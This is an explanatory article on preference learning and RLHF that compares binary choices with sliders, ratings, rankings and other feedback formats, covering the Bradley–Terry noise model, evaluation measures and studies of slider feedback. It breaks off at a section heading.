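# Richer feedback and binary choices in preference learning: what the theory and the interface studies show

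## What kinds of feedback are being compared?

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from their answers to questions about options. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want from a system, such as how a car should drive to suit its passenger or what makes a reply helpful. It became a standard part of training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a model to people's judgements and then train the system to score well against that model. Most of this work relies on asking people which of two options is better. Researchers in robotics and language modelling have also tried asking for more, such as how much better the chosen option is, how good it is on each quality, or what decided the choice. They want to know whether a system then learns faster or more accurately, and whether the gain justifies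 the extra time.

Binary choices alone already work surprisingly well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand.

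### From a choice to a reward function

With a language model, people compare texts instead of clips. Suppose a person asks an assistant a question and gets two replies. Reply A is almost entirely correct but long, while reply B is shorter and contains some errors. The person picks A, and the system has to work out what that choice implies about later replies.

The usual assumption is that the person's judgements follow a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number for how much the person values it. The simplest kind is linear. It takes some measurable qualities of the option, called features, multiplies each by a weight for how much the person cares about it, and adds up the results:

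r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · brevity

Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and this person's weights are 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. Reply A has accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.3, so its reward is 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2. Reply B has accuracy 0.5 and brevity 0.6, so its reward is 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. Roboticists use the same kind of weighted sum with more features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes driving style with seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

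The system knows the features but not the weights. If the person never made a mistake, choosing A would show only that 0.4 · w₁ is larger than 0.3 · w₂, so w₁ is more than three quarters of w₂. Weights of 4 and 2 satisfy that, but so do 1 and 1, or 100 and 1. A choice between another pair of replies rules out a different set of weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from choices as taking the intersection of the regions that remain after each one. Many A-or-B answers can therefore produce a fairly exact estimate, although no single answer contains a quantity.

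### The Bradley–Terry model and noise

People do make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close. The standard way to allow for this is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability of picking each reply depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the person picks each reply half the time. She picks the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. In the example above the gap is 1, so she would pick the reply she values less about 27 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate how likely one is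 to beat the other.

The noise level is how often, or how far, answers depart from what the person's reward function implies. In the formula, a number β multiplies the reward gap. Basu and colleagues call β a rationality coefficient, and a high β means little noise. With a reward gap of 1, the person picks the higher-reward option 73% of the time when β is 1, 88% when it is 2, 62% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it is 0. Doubling every weight has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling β, so choices alone can't distinguish strong preferences answered carelessly from mild preferences answered carefully. They determine the weights relative to one another, but not their overall size.

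The formula also underestimates how often people make mistakes when the gap is large, predicting almost none. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, whatever the clips show, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence on close calls. Participants judged the same pairs of assistant replies in two separate sessions. When they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The researchers left out the "slightly better" judgements when they tested their models because they thought them too unreliable.

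Training then infers the weights from the recorded choices, adjusting them to make those choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimizes the total penalty over all pairs, where the penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current weights give to the person's choice. If the current weights put the chosen reply 1 point ahead, the penalty is 0.31; if they put it 1 point behind, the penalty is 1.31. Developers of language models use the same penalty, but instead of listing features they train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for each reply.

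### Seven ways to ask

Researchers have compared feedback formats that differ in what the person sees on the screen. The wording below is illustrative and fits the example of the two replies.

| Format | The question | Possible answers | What it adds to a binary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which reply is better? | A or B | (baseline) |
| Soft choice | Which reply is better? | A, B or "about equal" | Whether the gap is close to zero |
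| Comparative slider | Which reply is better, and by how much? | A position between A and B | Magnitude |
| Rating | How good is this reply? | A score from 1 to 5 | Magnitude, for one reply at a time |
| Relevance checkbox | Which quality decided your choice? | Accuracy or brevity | The reason |
| Per-dimension slider | How accurate is this reply? How brief? | A position on each scale | Magnitude for each feature |
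| Ranking | Put these four replies in order. | An order from best to worst | More options at once |

Soft choices and comparative sliders differ only in how many positions they offer. Wilde and colleagues record a slider position as a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. If the slider can move only in steps of 1, it has three positions and is a soft choice. Steps of one half give five positions, which form the familiar scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Finer steps bring the answer closer to a measured quantity. If a person answers without error, a choice gives the system an inequality between the weights, while a slider position short of either end gives it an equation.

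Designers disagree about whether the scale should have a middle option. The argument for having one is that indifferent people answer noisily when they have to pick a side, whereas "about equal" indicates that the two rewards are close. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, left it out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs, and in 22% of the samples their averaged answers still rounded to zero, a tie, because some leaned one way and some the other. The team excluded those samples from training.

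With ratings, the person scores each reply separately, and the system subtracts one score from the other to estimate how strongly the person prefers one reply. This is coarse, since a person can give two replies a 3 and still like one of them more. The person also has to use the scale consistently, and if a developer pools ratings from many people, they all need to mean roughly the same thing by a 3.

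Graded comparisons bring some of that problem back, because someone has to decide where "slightly better" stops and "better" begins. In the raw answers of the 2024 dataset, annotators' agreement on direction and strength together was only 0.489, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded pairs where even those were far apart. For the successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired annotators through two vendors. Judgements from one vendor's staff clustered around a clear "better" for one side or the other, while those from the second vendor clustered near a tie. The researchers suspect that the first vendor trains people to give firmer verdicts, though the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier, which would make the replies more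 alike.

With the relevance checkbox, people also give a reason for their choice. Basu and colleagues first asked people which of two driving trajectories they preferred, and then which feature was "most responsible" for the difference in their preference. In the example of the two replies, the second question would add nothing, because accuracy is reply A's only advantage. It becomes useful when the preferred option has several advantages. If A were both more accurate and shorter, anyone who likes both qualities would choose it, so only the second question would give any information about how they weigh one against the other.

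With per-dimension scales, annotators rate each quality of a reply separately. In the 2024 Nvidia dataset, they scored every reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correctness score records how correct the annotator thinks the reply is, but not how much correctness matters to them. The system still has to learn this from an overall judgement or some other source.

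Ranking asks the same question as a binary choice, but about more than two options. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons. Wilde and colleagues point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. By the same arithmetic, a six-step graded answer can carry up to 2.6 bits, and a ranking of four replies up to 4.6. These are upper limits, and a person who answers noisily provides much less information.

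### Why binary choice is the default

Binary choice keeps the interface simple and the mental effort low. It also doesn't require a shared scale, since two annotators can disagree about what deserves a 3 and still agree that A is better than B. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says pairwise comparisons persist because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice, most commonly Bradley–Terry.

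Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is a reason to collect judgements instead of demonstrations, but it doesn't favour choices over ratings, since a rating is also a judgement.

Laboratories today usually collect richer feedback than a binary choice, but they usually don't train on the extra detail. According to Lambert, the most common technique is a graded comparison. Some developers use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, then reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. For the 2025 Nvidia dataset, annotators picked one of six grades, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They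 could also declare both replies invalid. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses another public dataset, MultiPref, whose annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and explained their reasons. Consumer products tend to ask for less, often just a thumbs up or down.

In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately. He calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but adds that richer signals are harder to collect and that few developers use them extensively. His account matters more than one practitioner's normally would because so little else is public. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how its makers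 collected it.

The added information may not reach the reward model. If a developer converts "A is much better" to "A" before training, the annotator has done extra work, but the model learns nothing from it about how strong the preference was. Even if the developer keeps the grade, the training formula has to use it well, and the grade has to contain more signal than noise.

Asking for richer feedback may also change the preference a person reports. Someone who has just scored two replies for accuracy and brevity may weigh those qualities differently when she chooses between them, and researchers have found that ratings and choices over the same items do not always agree. Lambert describes interface design as more art than science, since few people have studied how subtle changes to the interface affect users. If the format alters the preference, a system could learn efficiently from richer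 answers and still learn a different preference from the one the person would have given if asked only to choose.

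## How can one tell which kind of feedback teaches better?

Researchers can't observe a person's real reward function, so they can't directly check how closely a system has learned it. Some instead simulate a person with known reward weights and measure how closely the system recovers them. Others recruit real people and test whether the system can predict their answers or please them. These measures don't always agree, so which feedback format does best can depend on which measure a study reports.

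### Scoring a learner against known weights

Weight similarity is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. It is 1 when both give the features the same relative importance, and it falls as they diverge. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, which is sensible because choices alone don't determine that size.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for brevity, and the system has learned 0.6 and 0.8. Both weight vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But the system can still choose wrongly between an accurate but long reply, with features (1, 0), and a brief but inaccurate one, with features (0, 1). The person values them at 0.8 and 0.6 and prefers the first, while the system scores them at 0.6 and 0.8 and picks the second.

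Relative reward measures this kind of failure. It is the true reward of the system's pick divided by the true reward of the best option, here 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Regret is the difference between the two rewards, here 0.2. A system that had learned weights of 1 and 0 would have a weight similarity of only 0.8, yet it would pick the best option and have no regret. Wilde and colleagues point out that a weight similarity below 1 does not directly indicate how good the resulting behaviour will be.

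They also point out that relative reward applies only to the situations in the test. The system with weights of 1 and 0 ignores brevity, which did not hurt its result because accuracy happened to determine the better reply. Between replies with features (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 1), it would choose the first and collect 43% of the available reward, while the system with the swapped weights would choose correctly.

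The percentage also depends on where zero lies. If both replies in the first pair had another quality worth 10 points, the same wrong pick would earn 10.6 out of 10.8, or 98%. Regret would still be 0.2, but that is hard to interpret without a scale. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore use a normalised regret, which is 0 for the best possible behaviour and 1 for random behaviour. By this measure the wrong pick has a regret of 2, because a coin toss would earn 0.7 on average and the system earned 0.6. The same learner scores 0.96, 75% or worse than chance, depending on the measure.

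A neural reward model has no short list of weights to compare, but EPIC distance, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), compares two reward functions directly. It ignores differences that cannot change the best behaviour, such as doubling every reward. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), however, EPIC also evaluates the model on physically impossible movements, where the model's values are unreliable because such movements never occurred in training. A slower alternative is to train a simulated robot on the learned reward function and measure how much true reward it earns.

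The direct and indirect routes can give different answers. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly locomotion and driving tasks. The correlation between a learned reward function and the true one poorly predicted how well a robot performed after training on the learned one. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward functions that correlated poorly with the true one, while a four-legged robot did worse than expected with ones that correlated well. This may be partly because plain correlation penalises the harmless differences that EPIC ignores; *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that EPIC distance did predict performance.

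But a lower EPIC distance doesn't always mean better behaviour. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for a method that learns from several feedback types at once. In one small grid world, a mixture of comparisons and ratings came closest to the true reward function, with a distance of 0.380. The resulting behaviour scored 82 on a scale where 100 is roughly optimal. Demonstrations, in which the person shows the desired behaviour, gave a worse distance of 0.456 but a better score of 95.

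These numbers describe accuracy at a single moment. To measure learning speed, researchers repeat the measurement after every question and compare the curves, or compare results after a fixed number of questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, compares its conditions on normalised reward after ten questions. But if the task is easy, the learner may have found the best behaviour with every format by question ten, in which case the results won't show even a large early advantage.

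### Measures for real people

With real people, researchers can hold back some answers, train on the rest, and calculate how much probability the learned reward function gives to the held-back answers. They can calculate this held-out likelihood without knowing the true weights, but it is hard to interpret on its own, and noise can hide large errors. If the person with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 answers with β = 1, she picks the accurate reply only 55% of the time. Under the logarithmic penalty from training, where lower is better, a system with her exact weights averages 0.69 per answer and a system with the swapped weights averages 0.71. The penalties are almost equal, although the second system always picks the wrong reply. If she answered with β = 10, they would be 0.37 and 1.89. Wilde and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. With noisier users, two formats had nearly equal likelihoods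 even though they still differed in weight similarity.

Asking people whether they like the behaviour the system considers best seems a more direct test. Wilde and colleagues did this on a five-point scale and found no significant difference between their feedback formats, although the formats had differed clearly in held-out likelihood. Both results can be true, because the ratings covered only the system's first choice and already averaged around 4, which left little room for improvement. A system can find someone's favourite option and still be bad at predicting which of two mediocre ones she would prefer, and whether that matters depends on what the system is for.

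Researchers can also ask the same person the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which held two sessions three days apart, people preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases overall. This gives a rough upper limit on held-out accuracy. If each answer independently matches a stable preference 80% of the time, two answers agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Under that assumption, even a perfect reward model would predict only 80% of these people's answers, and a feedback format that produced a model with 78% accuracy would leave almost no room for improvement.

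Few researchers report this kind of repeat test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. An annotator's scores for the same reply can differ widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored an identical reply 87 one time and 54 another, though the researchers were looking for inconsistencies and this is not a typical case.

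Repeat agreement is also hard to compare across formats. Someone who answers at random will repeat a binary choice half the time, but will repeat an exact answer on a five-point scale only a fifth of the time. Average movement along the scale avoids this problem, but it is hard to compare with an agreement rate. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw pairs of replies again in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and there is no good way to tell whether that is more consistent than 68% agreement on a choice. Consistent answers also need not reflect what the person values, since someone who always picks the longer reply without reading it will pass any repeat test.

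### Simulated users, real users and assigned preferences

A simulated user is a formula with known weights and some added noise. Fatigue doesn't limit how many answers it can give, so Metz and colleagues could generate datasets of 10,000 items for each kind of feedback in each environment. Simulation can show whether a learning method makes good use of answers that follow the formula, but not whether people can give such answers. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) states this limit as its reason for adding a user study.

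In the simulations of Metz and colleagues, "descriptive" feedback, meaning a score for a general kind of situation, performed best in most environments. The researchers clustered similar moments and used the average true reward of each cluster as the simulated person's answer. That average is very nearly what the reward model has to predict. To match it, a person would have to score thousands of abstract situations correctly, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback in practice would be difficult. Their result is better evidence about what a reward model could do with this information than about what to ask people.

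Some evidence suggests that simulated ratings can roughly stand in for human ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated clips of simulated robots. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores, yet final performance differed only slightly. But the study had few participants and tested only ratings, so it can't show that the gap would be equally small for a slider or a binary choice. If people differ from simulated raters more in one format than in another, a simulated comparison of the two formats could be misleading.

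Studies of real people with their own preferences avoid that problem, and only they can show that a format works for the things people care about. But there are no true weights to compare the results with, so researchers have to judge a format by held-out answers, participants' verdicts and repeat tests.

The compromise is to tell real people which reward function to apply. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to judge paths across a grid of coloured tiles and showed them how many points each colour was worth. *CRED* (2026), a study of how robots should choose their questions, gave participants task instructions that defined a true reward function. The mistakes are then human, and the researchers can still calculate regret or correlation exactly. But the participants are applying a rule, which may be much easier than working out what they themselves want. In the tile study, they could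 also see how many steps each path spent on each colour, so they could calculate which path was better. They made few errors, and people choosing between two essays or two driving styles might make many more.

### What makes a comparison unfair

A simulated comparison favours richer feedback almost automatically when the simulated users follow the same model that the learner assumes. If a slider position is a noisy measurement of the reward gap, and the learner knows this, then the position must contain more information than a choice. Real people may not fit this model, because some push every slider to the end and others hardly move it. A fairer test gives the simulated users habits that the learner doesn't know about. Ghosal and colleagues did this with users who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, or attentive only to the most intense moments.

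The format of the held-out questions can also bias the result. If a study trains one system on sliders and another on choices, then tests both on slider answers, the first has an advantage unrelated to the person's values, because it may have learned how people use sliders. Wilde and colleagues' main test had this form, but they repeated it on a mixture of both kinds of answer and got the same ordering.

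The learning algorithm should also be the same, as far as possible. Metz and colleagues trained on ratings by minimising the squared error and on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a difference in results could come from the answers or from the training method. Baur and colleagues come closer to a fair test, since all their feedback types update one shared reward function, and only the formula for how a person produces an answer differs between types. No type did best in every task. Among the single types, demonstrations did best in a lunar-landing task and ratings did best at balancing a pole on a cart. The method of choosing questions should be kept the same too. In the tabletop task in *CRED*, three such methods gave median correlations of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51 with the true reward function, and differences that large could easily hide the effect of the answer format.

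Most studies count answers when they should measure the time people spend giving them. Suppose one format reaches a given accuracy after 20 binary choices at 4 seconds each, and another reaches it after 10 slider answers at 10 seconds each. The slider needs half as many answers but takes 100 seconds instead of 80. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers can measure feedback by number or by time, and that binary ratings are quick but researchers need more of them.

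Combining feedback types may also do better simply because it provides more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the continuous-control tasks. In the grid worlds, using one informative type for every answer often did better. Even this comparison counts a demonstration and a rating as one answer each.

### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

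The easiest error to overlook is a wrong noise level. Researchers often give every format the same β, or leave it at 1, although some questions are much harder to answer than others. Assuming too little noise (a high β) does more harm than assuming too much, which only makes the learner cautious. Suppose a person mistakenly prefers an option that is worth 1 point less to her. Under her true weights, this mistake has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% if it assumes β = 5. At β = 5, the learner therefore treats her true weights as almost certainly wrong and moves to others that fit the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

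They then tested whether estimating β separately for each kind of feedback helps. Their seven participants gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the other four and compared the resulting regret with that from a default β of 1. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant did nothing. Estimating β significantly lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

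A study that used the default throughout would have underestimated how much demonstrations can teach, while its estimate for comparisons would have barely changed. Simulations by Baur and colleagues show that this kind of error can reverse a ranking. In one grid world, demonstrations scored 80 and comparisons 59 when the learner assumed the right noise level. When the simulated users were noisier than the learner assumed, demonstrations fell to 15 and comparisons only to 47. Noise in the two formats has no common unit, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are more robust in general. But it does make any ranking suspect if the researchers never checked their noise settings.

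Even with the right settings, which format teaches better may depend on the person, so a result from attentive volunteers may not hold for tired annotators. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much a system could learn from its best available question, assuming people were equally noisy in every format. Demonstrations were more informative when people made few mistakes. Comparisons were more informative when people made many, because a comparison limits a careless person to two options that the system chose because they were useful.

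Estimating the noise is the difficult part in practice. The method in the tile study depends on people applying a reward function they were given, and their noise level may differ when they consult their own preferences. The method also failed to help with over-optimistic simulated users, because their errors were systematic and no value of β describes them well. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate is available. That is safer for interpreting answers, but a system that chooses its own questions will ask for too few comparisons if it underestimates how reliably people answer them.

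## Does a slider between two options teach more than a binary choice?

A slider shows how strongly a person prefers one option, so it can teach a system more than a binary choice. How much more depends on how accurately people place the slider and whether the system can work out what each person means by a position. Wilde and colleagues developed the theory for robots, then tested it in simulation and with two small groups of people. Sliders led to clearly better predictions of people's other answers, but people were not measurably happier with the robot's behaviour.

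### What one answer reveals

Suppose a person's weights for accuracy and brevity add up to 1. The system then has only w₁, the weight for accuracy, to learn, because w₂ is 1 − w₁. It shows her two replies, P and Q. P is 3 points better on accuracy and 1 point worse on brevity, so the reward gap is

r(P) − r(Q) = 3 · w₁ − w₂ = 4 · w₁ − 1

If she picks P and never makes mistakes, the gap is positive, so w₁ could be anything above 0.25, up to 1. Now suppose she has a slider whose P end stands for a reward gap of 3. If she moves it one third of the way from the centre towards P, the gap is 1, so 4 · w₁ − 1 = 1 and w₁ is exactly 0.5.

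With more features, the possible weights form a space with one dimension per feature. Each binary choice rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through this space. If weights can be negative as well as positive, the first choice rules out exactly half of them. A slider reading short of either end rules out far more, because it leaves only the weights that satisfy an equation. In principle, ten error-free readings on suitably varied pairs are enough to determine ten weights relative to one another, as well as how strong a preference the end of the slider represents, while ten binary choices still leave a region of possible weights.

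A slider has to end somewhere, however, and people can't show differences beyond that point. In Wilde and colleagues' model, the slider position grows in proportion to the reward gap until it reaches a saturation point, and after that it stays at the end:

slider position = reward gap / (α · largest possible gap), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The largest possible gap is between the options this person likes most and least, and α is the fraction of that gap at which she pushes the slider all the way. With α = 1, she does so only for the most extreme pair, while with α = 0.25 a quarter of the largest gap is enough. When she pushes the slider to the end, the system again gets an inequality, though a tighter one than a choice gives. In the example, if the end stood for a gap of 2 and she pushed the slider there, the gap would be at least 2 and w₁ at least 0.75.

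Wilde and colleagues prove that if people make no errors, the slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of a choice on the same questions. If a person prefers P to Q, her choice leaves every set of weights that rates P at least as high as Q. Her slider answer leaves only the weights that put P ahead by a particular amount, or by at least that amount if the slider is at the end. The choice would leave all of these weights too, so any mistake the system could make after the slider answer is one it could also make after the choice. The same holds after many questions, because the system keeps only the weights consistent with every answer. The proof doesn't show how much smaller the error becomes, and it doesn't cover people who place the slider inaccurately.

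### Inaccurate answers and an unknown scale

Wilde and colleagues model inaccuracy by adding a random, normally distributed error to the slider position and rounding the result to the slider's nearest step. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the example, a reading of one third could easily come from a true position anywhere between 0.13 and 0.53. Those positions correspond to reward gaps of 0.4 to 1.6, so the estimate of w₁ widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.35 to 0.65. The true value could also lie outside this range, which covers only one standard deviation in each direction.

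The gap that this person means by the end of the slider is also unknown. If it might be 2 or 4, an accurate reading of one third implies a gap of 0.67 or 1.33, and w₁ could be anything from about 0.42 to 0.58. Together, the two problems widen the range to about 0.32 to 0.78.

More questions can solve the scale problem. Suppose the system shows her a second pair, in which one reply is 1 point less accurate and 2 points briefer. The reward gap is now 2 − 3 · w₁, and she moves the slider one sixth of the way towards the briefer reply. If the end of the slider meant a gap of 2, her first answer would imply a w₁ of 0.42 and her second a w₁ of 0.56. If it meant a gap of 4, the answers would imply 0.58 and 0.44. The two answers agree only if it means a gap of 3, when both imply a w₁ of 0.5. Wilde and colleagues' system does this probabilistically, updating its estimates of the weights and α together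 after each answer. This works only if the person uses the slider consistently.

Wilde and colleagues estimated the noise in real people's answers from a pilot study with three men, who each answered 20 slider questions and 10 soft choices. A standard deviation of 0.35 best predicted their held-back answers. In the example, noise of that size gives a range for w₁ of 0.24 to 0.76, even if the system knows the scale. A correct choice of P already rules out values below 0.25, so a single slider answer mainly adds that w₁ is probably not close to 1. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that such a high noise estimate suggests their model of how people answer may be inaccurate.

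### The simulation

The main simulation used a driving task with ten features, such as smoothness, speed and distance to another car. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 random sets of weights and combined each with four values of α, which gave 284 simulated users per method. Each user answered 20 questions with a noise level of 0.1. They compared the slider with soft choice, in which users choose one option or answer "about equal".

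They tried three ways of picking questions. Information gain picks the question whose answer should reduce the system's uncertainty most. Maximum regret picks pairs where learning the wrong preference would cost the user most. The third way was to pick at random. According to the main text, sliders raised the final weight similarity from 0.77 to 0.86 with information gain, from 0.67 to 0.76 with maximum regret, and from 0.64 to 0.75 with random questions. The appendix gives slightly different final values, and also shows the results after ten questions:

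| How the system picked questions | Soft choice, 10 questions | Soft choice, 20 questions | Slider, 10 questions | Slider, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Maximum regret | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In all three rows, 10 slider answers taught the system more than 20 soft choices. Sliders with random questions did about as well as soft choices with the best selection method, so changing the format helped roughly as much as choosing the questions carefully. Sliders had a much smaller effect on the simulated car's behaviour. When questions were chosen by information gain, the car already collected 97% of the available reward after 20 soft choices, and sliders raised this to 100%.

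These simulated users give the slider an advantage, because they place it exactly as the learner assumes and far more accurately than the pilot participants did. When Wilde and colleagues raised the noise to 0.3, every method learned less, but the slider still led. Its lead was also smaller in an easier version of the task with four features.

The soft choice condition is also unusual, because Wilde and colleagues created it by rounding the slider position to −1, 0 or 1. A simulated user therefore answers "about equal" whenever she would have moved the slider less than halfway. The person in the example would have called P and Q about equal, although she clearly prefers P. Real people may give that answer only when the options are much closer. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding changes when users answer "about equal", but they consider the comparison fair because learning from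 soft choices worked better here than in an earlier study with a different noise model. They also report that strict binary choice did slightly worse than soft choice, but give no figures.

### The two studies with people

The human participants taught a robot arm how to bring a drink to a customer. They could have preferences about which drink it brought, how fast and how high it moved, which way a pan's handle pointed, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. They wrote down these preferences before starting, which may have made them more consistent than people usually are. They answered ten questions per method online, plus ten slider questions that the researchers held back to test the predictions. The researchers randomised the order of these sets.

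In the first study, with 18 people and randomly chosen questions, the average log-likelihood of the held-back answers was −51.2 with soft choice and −36.2 with the slider. In the second, with 14 people and questions chosen by information gain, it was −46.0 with soft choice and −28.8 with the slider. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). If these are natural logarithms, the system trained with the slider gave each held-back answer about five times as much probability as the one trained with soft choice.

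However, the held-back questions were slider questions. If the figures are the probabilities of exact positions, guessing evenly among the slider's 21 positions would score about −30, which is better than the soft choice results. The system may still have learned what people preferred, because it could also score badly by misjudging how far they move a slider, and soft choices reveal little about that.

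Wilde and colleagues repeated the test on mixed answers. They trained on only seven answers per method from the first study, then predicted three slider answers and three soft choices. The slider still did better (p < 0.05). This makes it less likely that its whole advantage came from learning how people use the slider, but half of the test answers were still slider positions, and they report no separate result for the soft choices.

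Participants' own ratings of the learned behaviour were less favourable to the slider. With random questions, soft choice averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the slider 3.6. With questions chosen by information gain, soft choice averaged 4.2 and the slider 4.5. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a good trajectory with either format, so a harder task might reveal a difference.

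Participants also rated soft choice easier than the slider, by 4.5 to 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 to 3.6 in the second. They did not consider the slider more expressive. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), which also compared feedback formats with real users, suggests that setting an exact value on a slider may take more mental effort than pressing a button or ranking options.

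### When the order of preferences is not enough

In the driving and drinks tasks, choices would eventually have led to the right weights, and the slider only sped up the learning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that for language models, no number of choices may be enough. Choices are ordinal feedback, which shows only which reply is better. Whitfill and Slocum want developers to collect cardinal feedback, which also measures how much better it is.

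Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of an assistant. Version A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while version B leaves the error in but improves the wording of two other answers. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2. Version B wins two of the three comparisons, although version A is far more valuable.

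The proof generalises the following example. Two versions of a model differ on two prompts, and each gives the better reply on one of them. Two developers agree about which reply is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would record identical comparisons, so any training method would give them both the same version, which would be the wrong one for one of the developers. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the two developers' answers would still be identical.

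Training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The proof depends on allowing any combination of preferences across prompts. If the same weights for accuracy and brevity apply everywhere, binary choices can reveal the trade-off, because some pairs will set a more accurate response against a briefer one. A neural reward model has no explicit rule that keeps the weights the same, but it carries over patterns from one prompt to another. *ResponseRank* points out that ordinary RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation to learn how strong preferences are. The proof therefore shows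 that binary choices can't guarantee the right trade-offs, but it doesn't show how often training gets them wrong.

People could also supply the missing information without giving a number. A developer could ask them which improvement matters more, the corrected medical answer or the better wording. This is still a binary choice, but it compares two reward gaps instead of two replies. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine a reward function up to its zero point and unit.

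Binary choices already carry some information about the strength of a preference if people make mistakes, because in the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a larger gap between the options. Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons not to rely on this. First, nearly everyone would prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements would count as equally important in the model. Second, preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to show how consistent people are.

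A slider partly solves this problem, but its range is limited. If people push it all the way to reject a reply that is merely poor, they can't show that a dangerous one is much worse.

### Asking what a better reply is worth

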